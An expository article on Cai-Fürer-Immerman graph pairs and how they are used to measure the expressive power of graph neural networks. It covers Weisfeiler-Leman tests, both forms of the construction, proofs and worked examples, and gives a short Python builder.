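# Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs as tests of graph neural network expressiveness

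## Graph neural networks and the Weisfeiler-Leman tests

The Weisfeiler-Leman tests are a family of algorithms for comparing graphs, numbered by increasing strength. Cai-Fürer-Immerman (CFI) graphs come in pairs. The two graphs in a pair differ in structure, but every Weisfeiler-Leman test below a level the builder can choose returns the same result for both. Cai, Fürer and Immerman (1992) introduced the construction in *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification* to settle a question in logic and complexity theory. Machine learning researchers now use it to measure how well graph neural networks can distinguish graphs. These networks take a graph, such as a molecule or a social network, as input. Theorems link the two subjects by comparing what the networks can distinguish with what the Weisfeiler-Leman tests can.

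### Isomorphism and message passing

A graph is a set of vertices with edges joining some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic when their vertices can be matched one-to-one so that two vertices share an edge in one graph exactly when their matches share an edge in the other. If the vertices have labels, such as atom types, the matching must preserve those too. Isomorphic graphs therefore differ only in the order in which their vertices are listed.

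One matching between the vertices of two graphs that preserves edges is enough to prove that the graphs are isomorphic. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder, because two graphs with 40 vertices have 40! possible matchings, about 8 × 10<sup>47</sup>, which is too many to try. The usual method is to compare an invariant, a quantity that does not depend on the order of the vertices. If its value differs between the two graphs, they are not isomorphic. The number of triangles and the output of a graph neural network are both invariants.

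Most graph neural networks work by message passing. Each vertex $v$ holds a vector $h_v$, which starts as an encoding of its label, or as the same constant everywhere if the graph has no labels. A layer then updates all the vectors at once. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write layer $t$ as

$$a_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big(\{\!\{ h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v) \}\!\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(t-1)}, a_v^{(t)}\big),$$

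where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$ and the double braces mark a multiset, a collection that ignores order but keeps repetitions. After the last layer a READOUT function, often a sum, turns the multiset of all vertex vectors into one vector $h_G$ for the whole graph. Training adjusts the weights inside these functions, and every vertex uses the same ones. No step depends on the order of the vertices, so isomorphic graphs always get the same output.

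A network can give two non-isomorphic graphs the same vector. Any classifier or regression applied to that vector then returns the same output for both graphs. If one graph is a toxic molecule and the other a harmless one, the model gets at least one of them wrong, however much data it trains on. Yang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman*, notes that this limit holds independently of the learning objective, which is why researchers study separation on its own. A network or a test *separates* two graphs when it gives them different outputs, and two graphs that a test does not separate are *indistinguishable* by that test.

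### The 1-WL test and its hold on message passing

The weakest Weisfeiler-Leman test, 1-WL or colour refinement, does to colours what message passing does to vectors. All vertices start with one colour, or with a colour for each label. In every round, each vertex gets a new colour computed from its own colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours:

$$c^{(t+1)}(v) = \mathrm{HASH}\big(c^{(t)}(v),\ \{\!\{ c^{(t)}(w) : w \in N(v) \}\!\}\big).$$

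HASH is injective, so it never maps two different inputs to the same colour. To compare two graphs, one runs the update on both with the same HASH and counts the vertices of each colour after every round. If the counts ever differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. The colour classes of a graph with $n$ vertices stop splitting after fewer than $n$ rounds. If the counts still agree at that point, 1-WL does not distinguish the graphs, but they may still be non-isomorphic.

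On a path of five vertices, the first round of refinement separates the two ends, which have one neighbour each, from the three inner vertices, which have two. The second round separates the middle vertex, whose neighbours are both inner vertices, from the other two inner vertices, which each have an end as a neighbour. Later rounds make no further splits.

1-WL cannot distinguish a hexagon from two separate triangles. Both graphs have six vertices and six edges, and every vertex has exactly two neighbours. All twelve vertices start with colour A. In round one, each has colour A and the neighbour multiset {{A, A}}, so each gets the same new colour B. No class has split, so the test stops with six vertices of colour B in each graph. The colours match even though the hexagon is connected and has no triangles, while the other graph is disconnected and has two. The same happens with any two regular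 graphs (graphs whose vertices all have the same number of neighbours) that have the same degree and the same number of vertices.

A message-passing network also fails to distinguish the two graphs. If every vertex starts with the value 1 and AGGREGATE is a sum, every vertex in both graphs receives 2 from its two neighbours and computes COMBINE(1, 2), so all the vertices get the same vector. Whatever the weights, READOUT then receives six identical vectors from each graph.

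Xu and colleagues proved in general that a message-passing network cannot separate two graphs that 1-WL fails to separate. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) proved this independently. The proof is by induction over layers. Vertices with the same initial colour start with the same vector. If two vertices have the same colour after round $t+1$, then, since HASH is injective, they had the same colour and the same multiset of neighbour colours after round $t$. By the induction hypothesis, they also had the same vector and the same multiset of neighbour vectors. The next layer takes only these as input, so it gives both vertices the same vector. Graphs with the same colour counts thus have the same readout. Message-passing networks are usually said to be *bounded by 1-WL*. More generally, a model is bounded by $k$-WL if it cannot separate any two graphs that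 $k$-WL fails to separate.

Some networks fall well short of the 1-WL bound. Xu and colleagues showed that a network with enough layers matches 1-WL if AGGREGATE, COMBINE and READOUT are all injective. They also showed that summing can achieve this but averaging and taking the maximum cannot, since the neighbourhoods {{a, b}} and {{a, a, b, b}}, for example, have the same mean and maximum. They therefore used sums in their architecture, the Graph Isomorphism Network.

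The bound also assumes that the initial vectors carry nothing beyond the labels, which is easy to violate by accident. According to Grohe's *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021), a message-passing network can express every invariant function on graphs if each vertex instead starts with random numbers.

1-WL separates almost all pairs of random graphs. Babai, Erdős and Selkow showed that it gives normal forms for all but a fraction $n^{-1/7}$ of the graphs on $n$ vertices, and later work reduced this fraction much further. Random pairs are therefore nearly useless for testing whether a network exceeds 1-WL.

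### Colouring tuples instead of vertices

Stronger tests colour ordered $k$-tuples of vertices. The initial colour of a tuple $\mathbf{v} = (v_1, \dots, v_k)$ records which of its entries are equal, which are adjacent, and what their labels are. Each round then collects the colours of the tuples $\mathbf{v}[w/i]$, formed by replacing the $i$-th entry of $\mathbf{v}$ with a vertex $w$. The literature has two ways of collecting these colours, and they differ in strength.

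The folklore test, $k$-FWL, puts the same vertex $w$ into every position in turn and keeps the $k$ resulting colours together:

$$c^{(t+1)}(\mathbf{v}) = \mathrm{HASH}\Big(c^{(t)}(\mathbf{v}),\ \{\!\{ \big(c^{(t)}(\mathbf{v}[w/1]), \dots, c^{(t)}(\mathbf{v}[w/k])\big) : w \in V \}\!\}\Big).$$

The version usual in machine learning, $k$-WL, makes a separate multiset for each position:

$$c^{(t+1)}(\mathbf{v}) = \mathrm{HASH}\Big(c^{(t)}(\mathbf{v}),\ \{\!\{ c^{(t)}(\mathbf{v}[w/1]) : w \in V \}\!\},\ \dots,\ \{\!\{ c^{(t)}(\mathbf{v}[w/k]) : w \in V \}\!\}\Big).$$

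Both formulas are for $k \geq 2$. With $k = 1$ they would count the colours of all vertices and ignore adjacency, so colour refinement is defined separately and serves as the one-dimensional case of both.

A single pair of vertices shows the effect of the difference. Let $u$ and $v$ be adjacent vertices, first in the two triangles and then in the hexagon, and let $w$ range over all six vertices of the graph. Each $w$ gives two pairs, $(w, v)$ and $(u, w)$. Each pair starts with one of three colours: "=" if its entries are the same vertex, E if they are adjacent, and N otherwise.

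| Colour of $(w,v)$, colour of $(u,w)$ | Vertices $w$ in the two triangles | Vertices $w$ in the hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| E, = | 1 | 1 |
| =, E | 1 | 1 |
| E, E | 1 | 0 |
| E, N | 0 | 1 |
| N, E | 0 | 1 |
| N, N | 3 | 2 |

2-FWL keeps the rows of this table, which differ between the two graphs, so it separates them in one round. The most important entry is "E, E", which represents a common neighbour of $u$ and $v$ and so closes a triangle. 2-WL keeps only the totals for each position, which are one "=", two E and three N for both $(w, v)$ and $(u, w)$ in both graphs. Non-adjacent pairs and pairs of the form $(u, u)$ give the same totals, so the three initial colours never split, and 2-WL does no better than 1-WL on this example.

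Grohe calls the machine-learning version "oblivious" because, when it replaces one entry of a tuple with $w$, it doesn't record the effect of putting the same $w$ in the other positions. Adding one dimension makes up for this. 3-WL separates the hexagon from the two triangles before any refinement, since the triangles contain twelve ordered triples of mutually adjacent vertices and the hexagon contains none.

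### Converting between the numberings

Grohe proved that this exchange of one dimension for the context works for every $k \geq 1$, so $k$-FWL and $(k+1)$-WL separate exactly the same pairs of graphs. If $k$-FWL separates a pair in $t$ rounds, $(k+1)$-WL also separates it in $t$ rounds. If $(k+1)$-WL separates a pair in $t$ rounds, $k$-FWL needs at most $t+1$.

| Name in machine learning | Same power as | Counting logic | Usual name in theory papers | Tuples to store in the folklore form |
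|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-WL, 2-WL | colour refinement | 2 variables | 1-dimensional WL | $n$ |
| 3-WL | 2-FWL | 3 variables | 2-dimensional WL | $n^2$ |
| 4-WL | 3-FWL | 4 variables | 3-dimensional WL | $n^3$ |
| $k$-WL, $k \geq 3$ | $(k-1)$-FWL | $k$ variables | $(k-1)$-dimensional WL | $n^{k-1}$ |

The last column helps in choosing which test to run. 3-FWL is preferable to 4-WL because it gives the same answer on every pair of graphs and stores $n^3$ colours instead of $n^4$.

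The logic column refers to first-order logic with counting. Its sentences combine the statements "$x$ and $y$ are adjacent" and "$x$ equals $y$" using *and*, *or*, *not* and quantifiers of the form "there are at least $p$ vertices $x$ such that". A sentence's complexity is the number of different variable names it uses, and it may reuse a name once the name's earlier role is over. For $k \geq 2$, two graphs are indistinguishable by $k$-WL exactly when they satisfy the same sentences with $k$ variables. The correspondence is natural because the multiset for position $i$ holds the information that a quantifier over the $i$-th variable can use. "There are $x$, $y$ and $z$, each adjacent to the other two" uses three variables and is true of the triangles but not of the hexagon, and no sentence with two variables separates these graphs. The counting quantifiers are essential here, since "Every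 vertex has at least 17 neighbours" takes two variables with them and at least 18 without.

In theory papers, "$k$-WL" or "$k$-dimensional WL" mostly means what machine learning calls $k$-FWL. Cai and colleagues used the name this way in 1992, for an update that substitutes one vertex into each of the $k$ positions and keeps the resulting colours together. Grohe follows the same usage, as do Raßmann, Schindling and Schweitzer (2024) in *Finite Variable Counting Logics with Restricted Requantification*. Morris and colleagues in 2018 and Yang in 2026 use the machine-learning numbering, and both point out the difference.

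However, a paper's field does not reliably indicate its notation. *The Logical Expressiveness of Topological Neural Networks* (2026), a machine-learning paper, uses "k-WL" for the folklore test and "k-OWL" for the oblivious one. In the survey *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning*, Morris, Lipman and colleagues (2021) avoid the clash by writing $k$-FWL and $k$-OWL throughout their definitions.

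When the name is ambiguous, the formula shows which version of the test a paper uses. The folklore version collects one multiset of $k$-tuples of colours, while the machine-learning version collects $k$ separate multisets. Confusing the two shifts the level by one, which does more harm for some results than for others. If a theory paper states that 3-WL fails to separate some pair, then 4-WL fails in machine-learning terms, and a reader who forgets to convert ends up with a claim that is true but too weak. If the paper states that 3-WL *does* separate the pair, the unconverted claim may be false, because the proof covers only 4-WL in machine-learning terms. Results stated in numbers of variables need no conversion for $k \geq 2$, because $k$ variables correspond to the machine-learning version of $k$-WL.

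Leman's name has two spellings in the literature. Andrei Leman, who published the two-dimensional test with Boris Weisfeiler in 1968, preferred "Leman" to the transcription "Lehman", according to the survey by Morris and colleagues. Many papers use "Lehman", including the 1992 paper by Cai, Fürer and Immerman, and so do some established terms such as "Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel", so a literature search should include both spellings.

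### What researchers hoped for before 1992

A network that distinguishes the hexagon from the triangles exceeds 1-WL. Pairs of graphs that 2-FWL cannot separate are also easy to find. In a strongly regular graph, all vertices have the same degree, and the number of common neighbours of two vertices depends only on whether the two are adjacent. The counts that 2-FWL collects for a pair of vertices therefore depend only on the pair's initial colour, so the colours never split. The standard example is the Shrikhande graph and the 4 × 4 rook's graph. Both have 16 vertices of degree 6, and in both, any two vertices have exactly two common neighbours. 2-FWL does not separate them, although the rook's graph contains eight sets of four mutually adjacent vertices and the Shrikhande graph contains none. From 3-FWL upwards, pairs that defeat the test are much harder to find, and for a long time it was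 reasonable to suspect that there were none.

For fixed $k$, $k$-FWL runs in time $O(k^2 n^{k+1} \log n)$, so if some fixed $k$ had separated all non-isomorphic graphs, $k$-FWL would have decided graph isomorphism in polynomial time. A dimension $k$ that grew like $\log n$ would have given a running time of roughly $n^{\log n}$, much faster than the $\exp(n^{1/2+o(1)})$ of the best general algorithm then known. Weisfeiler and Leman had asked whether a slowly growing dimension would suffice, though for a restricted form of the test that may be weaker.

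Cai and colleagues recount the evidence that had made people hopeful. Cameron and, independently, Gol'fand had shown that the five-dimensional folklore test makes progress beyond its initial colours on every graph except the pentagon, one graph with nine vertices, disjoint unions of equally large complete graphs, and the complements of such unions. These exceptions are so symmetric that there is nothing left to split. Gary Miller had shown that dimension $\log n$ suffices for certain strongly regular graphs and for Latin squares, which had been considered difficult cases. Lipton had shown that a fixed dimension suffices for a class of highly symmetric graphs of degree 3.

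None of this was a proof, because making some progress on a graph does not guarantee finding every difference in it, and the other results covered only special classes. Still, two of the 1992 paper's three authors had earlier conjectured that a fixed dimension would be enough for graphs of bounded degree, and until that paper appeared nobody knew whether four variables (4-WL) might be enough for all graphs.

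No fixed number of variables is enough to distinguish every pair of non-isomorphic graphs in first-order logic with counting. Cai and colleagues proved that the number has to grow in proportion to the number of vertices, so $\log n$ variables are not enough either. For every $k$, their construction gives two non-isomorphic graphs with only $O(k)$ vertices that $k$-FWL fails to separate, even when every vertex has degree 3.

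## How to build a CFI pair

The construction turns a connected graph, called the base graph, into two larger graphs. It replaces each base vertex with a small group of vertices called a gadget, and each base edge with connections between the gadgets at its two ends. The two larger graphs differ only along one base edge, where the connections run parallel in one graph and cross in the other. This crossing is called the twist, and it makes the two graphs non-isomorphic for any connected base graph. How hard they are to tell apart depends on the base graph's treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree.

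Two forms of the construction are in use. The original form, from 1992, has vertices both inside each gadget and on its border. The compact form drops the border vertices, which makes the graphs smaller and the definition shorter.

### The original form

Take a base vertex of degree $d$ and number its edges from 1 to $d$. Cai and colleagues replace the vertex with a gadget that has two kinds of vertices:

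- $2d$ outer vertices, namely a pair $a_i, b_i$ for each edge $i$;
- $2^{d-1}$ inner vertices, namely one vertex $m_S$ for each subset $S$ of $\{1, \dots, d\}$ with an even number of elements.

The inner vertex $m_S$ is adjacent to $a_i$ if $i$ is in $S$ and to $b_i$ if it is not. The gadget has no other edges. Each inner vertex is therefore adjacent to one vertex from every outer pair, and the number of $a$'s among its neighbours is always even. For $d = 3$ the gadget has four inner and six outer vertices:

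| Inner vertex | Its neighbours |
|---|---|
| $m_\varnothing$ | $b_1, b_2, b_3$ |
| $m_{\{1,2\}}$ | $a_1, a_2, b_3$ |
| $m_{\{1,3\}}$ | $a_1, b_2, a_3$ |
| $m_{\{2,3\}}$ | $b_1, a_2, a_3$ |

The construction works because exchanging the names $a$ and $b$ in some of the pairs preserves the gadget exactly when the number of those pairs is even. Exchanging them in pairs 1 and 2 turns the first row of the table into $a_1, a_2, b_3$, which is the second row, and the second into the first. The third and fourth rows also trade places, so the gadget is unchanged. Exchanging them in pair 1 only turns the first row into $a_1, b_2, b_3$, which contains a single $a$ and matches no row. In general, exchanging the names in the pairs in a set $T$ turns the neighbours of $m_S$ into those of $m_{S \triangle T}$, where $S \triangle T$ is the set of elements in exactly one of $S$ and $T$. Since $S$ has an even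 number of elements, $S \triangle T$ does too exactly when $T$ does. The gadget therefore has $2^{d-1}$ symmetries that keep each outer pair in place, one for each $T$ with an even number of elements.

For each base edge $uv$, the gadget of $u$ reserves an outer pair, $a(u,v)$ and $b(u,v)$, and the gadget of $v$ reserves $a(v,u)$ and $b(v,u)$. In the untwisted graph, two edges replace each base edge, one joining $a(u,v)$ to $a(v,u)$ and the other joining $b(u,v)$ to $b(v,u)$. The twisted graph is identical except at one freely chosen base edge, where $a(u,v)$ is joined to $b(v,u)$ and $b(u,v)$ to $a(v,u)$.

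Cai and colleagues require every base vertex to have degree at least 2. They also colour the vertices so that inner vertices differ from outer ones and each gadget inherits the colour of its base vertex. Machine learning benchmarks usually need uncoloured graphs, and *Some remarks on the uncolored versions of the original CFI-graphs* (2025) treats these separately.

### Only the parity of the number of twists matters

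The twisted edge can be any edge of the base graph, and one could also twist several. Up to isomorphism, though, each base graph gives only two graphs, one for an even number of twists and one for an odd number.

Twists can move. Suppose two base edges $e$ and $f$ meet at a vertex $v$, and we exchange the names $a$ and $b$ in the two pairs that the gadget of $v$ reserves for them. The gadget itself does not change, because the number of exchanges is even. But along both $e$ and $f$, parallel edges now count as crossed and crossed edges as parallel. If only $e$ had a twist, the twist is now on $f$ instead, and if both had one, the two twists cancel. Repeating this step along a path carries a twist to any edge of a connected base graph, so an even number of twists reduces to none and an odd number to one. For this reason, *On the Combinatorial Power of the Weisfeiler-Lehman Algorithm* (Fürer,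 2017) describes the location of a twist as undefined.

It remains to show that a single twist cannot be undone. Suppose there were an isomorphism $\varphi$ from the untwisted graph to the twisted one. Because $\varphi$ preserves colours, it maps gadgets to gadgets and outer pairs to outer pairs. We say that $\varphi$ *switches* a pair if it maps the pair's $a$ to a $b$. Cai and colleagues count the switched pairs in two ways.

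1. **Along the base edges.** Each base edge has one outer pair at each end, and in the untwisted graph the two $a$'s are adjacent. Their images must be adjacent too. If the image is a parallel connection, the images are two $a$'s or two $b$'s, so $\varphi$ switches neither pair or both. Exactly one base edge has the twisted connection as its image, and there the images are an $a$ and a $b$, so $\varphi$ switches one pair. The total is odd.
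2. **Gadget by gadget.** In each gadget, the inner vertex $m_\varnothing$ is adjacent only to $b$'s. Its image is an inner vertex, which has an even number of $a$'s among its neighbours. Each of these $a$'s is the image of a $b$ and so belongs to a switched pair, and every switched pair contributes one. Each gadget therefore has an even number of switched pairs, and the total is even.

No number is both odd and even, so $\varphi$ does not exist.

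*Compressing CFI Graphs and Lower Bounds for the Weisfeiler-Leman Refinements* (2023) states the general rule. Let $f(e)$ be 1 if the base edge $e$ has a twist and 0 otherwise, and let $g(e)$ be the same for a second choice of twists on the same base graph. The two resulting graphs are isomorphic if and only if $\sum_e f(e) \equiv \sum_e g(e) \pmod 2$. A base graph with 30 edges allows $2^{30}$ choices of twists, about a billion, but they produce only two graphs up to isomorphism. Twisting a different edge therefore gives the same pair again, and making a new pair requires a new base graph.

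### The compact form

The outer vertices only pass information from one gadget to the next, so one can bypass them. *Benchmark Graphs for Practical Graph Isomorphism* (Neuen and Schweitzer, 2017) does this in two steps. It first merges each pair of outer vertices that an edge would otherwise join. It then deletes the merged vertices and joins any two inner vertices from neighbouring gadgets that were adjacent to the same merged vertex. For a base graph with $n$ vertices, all of degree 3, these steps reduce the number of vertices from $10n$ to $7n$ and then to $4n$.

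One can also define the result directly. Let $E(v)$ be the set of base edges at $v$. The vertices of the untwisted graph are all pairs $(v, S)$ where $v$ is a base vertex and $S$ is a subset of $E(v)$ with an even number of elements. Adjacency follows the rule

$$(u,S) \sim (v,T) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad uv \text{ is a base edge, and } uv \in S \text{ exactly when } uv \in T.$$

Two vertices in neighbouring gadgets are thus adjacent when both of their sets contain the base edge between the two gadgets or neither does. The twisted graph uses the same rule, but at one base vertex the sets $S$ have odd size instead of even. Hordan, Dym and Seppelt (2026) give the definition in this form in *Weisfeiler-Leman Is Incomplete on Simple Spectrum Graphs, so Canonicalize Them*. Göbel, Goldberg and Roth (2024), in *The Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension of Conjunctive Queries*, use sets of neighbours of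 $v$ instead of sets of edges at $v$, which is equivalent because each edge at $v$ is determined by its other end.

Using odd sets at a vertex $v$ is equivalent to keeping the even sets and crossing the connections along one base edge $e$ at $v$. Replacing every set $S$ at $v$ with $S \triangle \{e\}$ removes $e$ from the sets that contain it and adds it to those that don't, so every even set becomes odd. It also reverses the condition for adjacency along $e$, from "both contain $e$ or neither does" to "exactly one contains $e$". Odd sets at $v$ with the usual rule along $e$ therefore describe the same graph as even sets at $v$ with the reversed rule.

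Fürer pictures the gadget for a base vertex of degree 3 as four vertices at the corners of a square, with no edges between them. The corners can be split into two halves in three ways: top and bottom, left and right, or the two diagonals. Each of the three base edges uses a different split, which separates the vertices whose sets contain that edge from those whose sets do not. Each base edge becomes eight edges, which join each half at one end completely to one half at the other end. A twist swaps which halves are joined.

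The definition translates into a few lines of Python with the graph library NetworkX:

```python
from itertools import combinations
import networkx as nx

def compact_cfi(base, odd_at=None):
    sets = {}
    for v in base:
        edges = [frozenset((v, u)) for u in base[v]]
        start = 1 if v == odd_at else 0
        sets[v] = [frozenset(S)
                   for size in range(start, len(edges) + 1, 2)
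                   for S in combinations(edges, size)]
    H = nx.Graph()
    H.add_nodes_from((v, S) for v in base for S in sets[v])
    for u, v in base.edges:
        e = frozenset((u, v))
        H.add_edges_from(((u, S), (v, T))
                         for S in sets[u] for T in sets[v]
                         if (e in S) == (e in T))
    return H
```

Calling the function once without `odd_at` and once with any base vertex as `odd_at` gives the two graphs of the pair.

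The compact form also allows a second proof of non-isomorphism, which doesn't need colours and shows where the two graphs differ. We look for a copy of the base graph inside the larger graph by choosing one vertex $(v, S_v)$ from each gadget so that the chosen vertices are adjacent wherever their base vertices are. For every base edge $uv$, this requires that $S_u$ and $S_v$ either both contain $uv$ or both omit it. The sets then define a single set $Z$ of base edges, with $S_v$ consisting of the edges of $Z$ at $v$.

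In the untwisted graph, $Z$ must have an even number of edges at every base vertex. The empty set and every cycle satisfy this condition. A connected base graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges has exactly $2^{m-n+1}$ such sets, so the untwisted graph contains that many copies of this kind. In the twisted graph, $Z$ would need an odd number of edges at one vertex and an even number at all the others. The sum of these numbers would be odd, but it counts each edge of $Z$ twice, once at each end, so it must be even. The twisted graph therefore contains no copies of this kind.

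This does not quite finish the proof, because without colours an isomorphism need not map each gadget to its counterpart. *Oddomorphisms and homomorphism indistinguishability over graphs of bounded degree* (Roberson, 2022) closes the gap by counting homomorphisms, which are maps between graphs that send adjacent vertices to adjacent vertices. Let $F$ be any graph. A homomorphism from $F$ to either CFI graph sends each vertex of $F$ to some $(v,S)$, and dropping the sets $S$ leaves a homomorphism from $F$ to the base graph. For each fixed homomorphism to the base graph, the possible choices of the sets are the solutions of a system of linear equations modulo 2. The systems for the two CFI graphs have the same left-hand sides, but the right-hand sides are all zero for the untwisted graph and can include ones for the twisted graph.

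A linear system whose right-hand side is all zeros always has a solution. Changing the right-hand side either preserves the number of solutions or reduces it to zero. So there are never more homomorphisms from $F$ to the twisted graph than to the untwisted one. If $F$ is the base graph, there are strictly fewer, because the identity map contributes $2^{m-n+1}$ homomorphisms to the untwisted graph and none to the twisted one. Isomorphic graphs have the same number of homomorphisms from every $F$, so the two graphs are not isomorphic.

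### A first example: the triangle

Let the base graph be a triangle with vertices 0, 1 and 2. Each base vertex $v$ has two edges, so its gadget has two vertices, $v_\varnothing$ for the empty set and $v_\mathrm{full}$ for the set of both edges.

In the untwisted graph, two empty sets agree on every edge, as do two full sets, but an empty set and a full set never agree. So the vertices $0_\varnothing, 1_\varnothing, 2_\varnothing$ form one triangle and $0_\mathrm{full}, 1_\mathrm{full}, 2_\mathrm{full}$ form another. These triangles are the $2^{3-3+1} = 2$ copies of the base graph.

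For the twisted graph, use odd sets at vertex 0. Its gadget now consists of $0_{\{01\}}$ and $0_{\{02\}}$, whose sets contain one edge each. The vertex $0_{\{01\}}$ is adjacent to $1_\mathrm{full}$, because both sets contain the edge 01, and to $2_\varnothing$, because neither set contains the edge 02. In the same way, $0_{\{02\}}$ is adjacent to $1_\varnothing$ and $2_\mathrm{full}$. The edges between the gadgets of 1 and 2 stay as they were. Following them around gives

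$$0_{\{01\}} - 1_\mathrm{full} - 2_\mathrm{full} - 0_{\{02\}} - 1_\varnothing - 2_\varnothing - 0_{\{01\}},$$

which is a hexagon. The pair that 1-WL fails to separate, two triangles and a hexagon, is thus the smallest CFI pair over a base graph without vertices of degree 1. The two graphs resemble the edges of a paper band: an ordinary band has two separate edges, and a band with a half-twist has a single edge that goes around twice.

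The original form gives the same result with longer cycles. A gadget of degree 2 consists of two separate paths, one from $a_1$ through $m_{\{1,2\}}$ to $a_2$ and the other from $b_1$ through $m_\varnothing$ to $b_2$. Over the triangle, these paths join into two cycles of length 9 in the untwisted graph and one cycle of length 18 in the twisted graph.

### A second example: the complete graph on four vertices

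The complete graph $K_4$ has four vertices and is the smallest graph in which every vertex has degree 3. With $K_4$ as the base graph, both CFI graphs have 16 vertices, because each gadget in the compact form has four. The base vertices are numbered 1 to 4, and 1{2,3} denotes the vertex in the gadget of 1 whose set contains the edges to 2 and 3. In the untwisted graph, the gadget of 1 consists of 1∅, 1{2,3}, 1{2,4} and 1{3,4}.

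Every vertex has six neighbours in both graphs. In each of the three other gadgets, two of the four sets contain the connecting edge and two do not, so the vertex has two neighbours there.

Every two vertices have exactly two common neighbours. There are two cases:

- **Both vertices lie in the same gadget.** Their sets are different and have the same parity, so they differ on exactly two of the three edges. A common neighbour must lie across the one edge on which they agree, and the gadget there has two suitable vertices.
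- **The vertices lie in different gadgets $i$ and $j$.** A common neighbour must lie in one of the two remaining gadgets. In each, the two given vertices fix whether its set contains the edge to $i$ and the edge to $j$. The parity rule then fixes the third edge. That leaves one common neighbour in each gadget and two in total.

Neither case depends on whether the sets are even or odd, so both graphs are strongly regular with the same parameters. 2-FWL therefore fails to separate them, and so does 3-WL.

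The number of 4-cliques, sets of four mutually adjacent vertices, does separate them. Vertices in the same gadget are never adjacent, so a 4-clique must contain one vertex from each gadget. It is therefore a copy of the base graph of the kind described above and corresponds to a set $Z$ of edges of $K_4$. In the untwisted graph, $Z$ must have an even number of edges at every vertex. The possible sets are the empty set, the four triangles and the three cycles of length 4. This gives eight 4-cliques, matching the formula $2^{6-4+1} = 8$. In the twisted graph, no suitable $Z$ exists, so there are no 4-cliques.

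The eight cliques also reveal which graph the untwisted one is. Put the empty set and the three 4-cycles in the rows of a table and the four triangles in its columns. Each entry is the one vertex that the row's clique and the column's clique have in common:

| | Triangle 123 | Triangle 124 | Triangle 134 | Triangle 234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Empty set** | 4∅ | 3∅ | 2∅ | 1∅ |
| **Cycle 1-2-3-4** | 2{1,3} | 1{2,4} | 4{1,3} | 3{2,4} |
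| **Cycle 1-2-4-3** | 1{2,3} | 2{1,4} | 3{1,4} | 4{2,3} |
| **Cycle 1-3-2-4** | 3{1,2} | 4{1,2} | 1{3,4} | 2{3,4} |

Each of the 16 vertices appears once. Vertices in the same row or column belong to a common clique, so they are adjacent. This already gives every vertex six neighbours, so there are no other edges. The untwisted graph is therefore the 4 × 4 rook's graph, in which the vertices are the squares of a board and two squares are adjacent if a rook could move from one to the other. Each gadget has one vertex in every row and column, so no two of its four vertices are adjacent.

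The twisted graph has the same parameters as the rook's graph but no 4-clique, so it is not the rook's graph. Only two strongly regular graphs have these parameters, and *Strongly regular configurations* (2021) identifies them as the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph. The twisted graph must therefore be the Shrikhande graph, so the standard example of a pair that 3-WL cannot separate is a CFI pair. Yang uses the same difference, eight 4-cliques in the rook's graph and none in the Shrikhande graph, to show that a test working on pairs of edges can separate graphs that 3-WL cannot.

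The six neighbours of any vertex lie in the three other gadgets, and the edges among them form a CFI graph over the triangle of the three other base vertices, as in the triangle example. In the untwisted graph the neighbours of each vertex form two triangles, and in the twisted graph they form a hexagon. A quick way to check an implementation is to count the 4-cliques in the untwisted graph. Each of its 16 vertices belongs to two, so there must be 16 × 2 / 4 = 8.

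Fürer used this pair to study which cycles 2-FWL can count. Since the twist can move to any base edge, a pattern that leaves some base edge unused cannot occur more often in one graph than in the other: one can move the twist to the unused edge, where it makes no difference. A cycle whose number differs must therefore pass along all six edges of $K_4$. Every vertex of $K_4$ has an odd degree, so a closed walk through all the edges has to repeat at least two of them, and its length is at least 8. Fürer's computer count agrees:

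| Cycle length | Untwisted graph | Twisted graph |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 288 | 288 |
| 6 | 1,248 | 1,248 |
| 7 | 4,032 | 4,032 |
| 8 | 11,952 | 11,688 |
| 10 | 91,296 | 92,256 |
| 16 | 284,112 | 281,232 |

The twisted graph has more cycles of length 10, although no graph has more homomorphisms to it than to the untwisted graph. This is possible because a homomorphism, unlike a cycle, can visit a vertex more than once. Fürer also proved that 2-FWL determines the number of cycles of each length up to 6 in every graph. The row for length 8 shows that it does not always determine the number of 8-cycles.

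### Choosing between the two forms

If every base vertex has degree $d$, a gadget has $2^{d-1} + 2d$ vertices in the original form and $2^{d-1}$ in the compact form. Each base edge accounts for $2^d + 2$ edges in the original form, counting its share of the edges inside the gadgets, and for $2^{2d-3}$ in the compact form. For base graphs with 20 vertices, this gives the following sizes for each graph of the pair:

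| Degree in the base graph | Original form: vertices | Original form: edges | Compact form: vertices | Compact form: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 300 | 80 | 240 |
| 4 | 320 | 720 | 160 | 1,280 |
| 5 | 520 | 1,700 | 320 | 6,400 |

At degree 3 the compact form is smaller in every respect. The difference in size matters most for the higher tests, whose memory grows as a power of the number of vertices. 3-FWL stores $200^3$ = 8,000,000 colours for a graph in the original form and $80^3$ = 512,000 in the compact form. Message passing also needs fewer layers in the compact form, because information travels from an inner vertex of one gadget to an inner vertex of the next in one step instead of three.

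Lichter, Raßmann and Schweitzer (2024) show in *Computational complexity of the Weisfeiler-Leman dimension* that for every $k \geq 3$, $k$-WL separates the compact CFI pair, which drops the outer vertices, exactly when it separates the original pair. For a related family of graphs, built to have no symmetries, Neuen and Schweitzer warn that bypassing vertices could make the graphs easier because it can lose some of the combinatorial structure. In their experiments, the reduced graphs were harder overall, but their difficulty varied more from one graph to the next.

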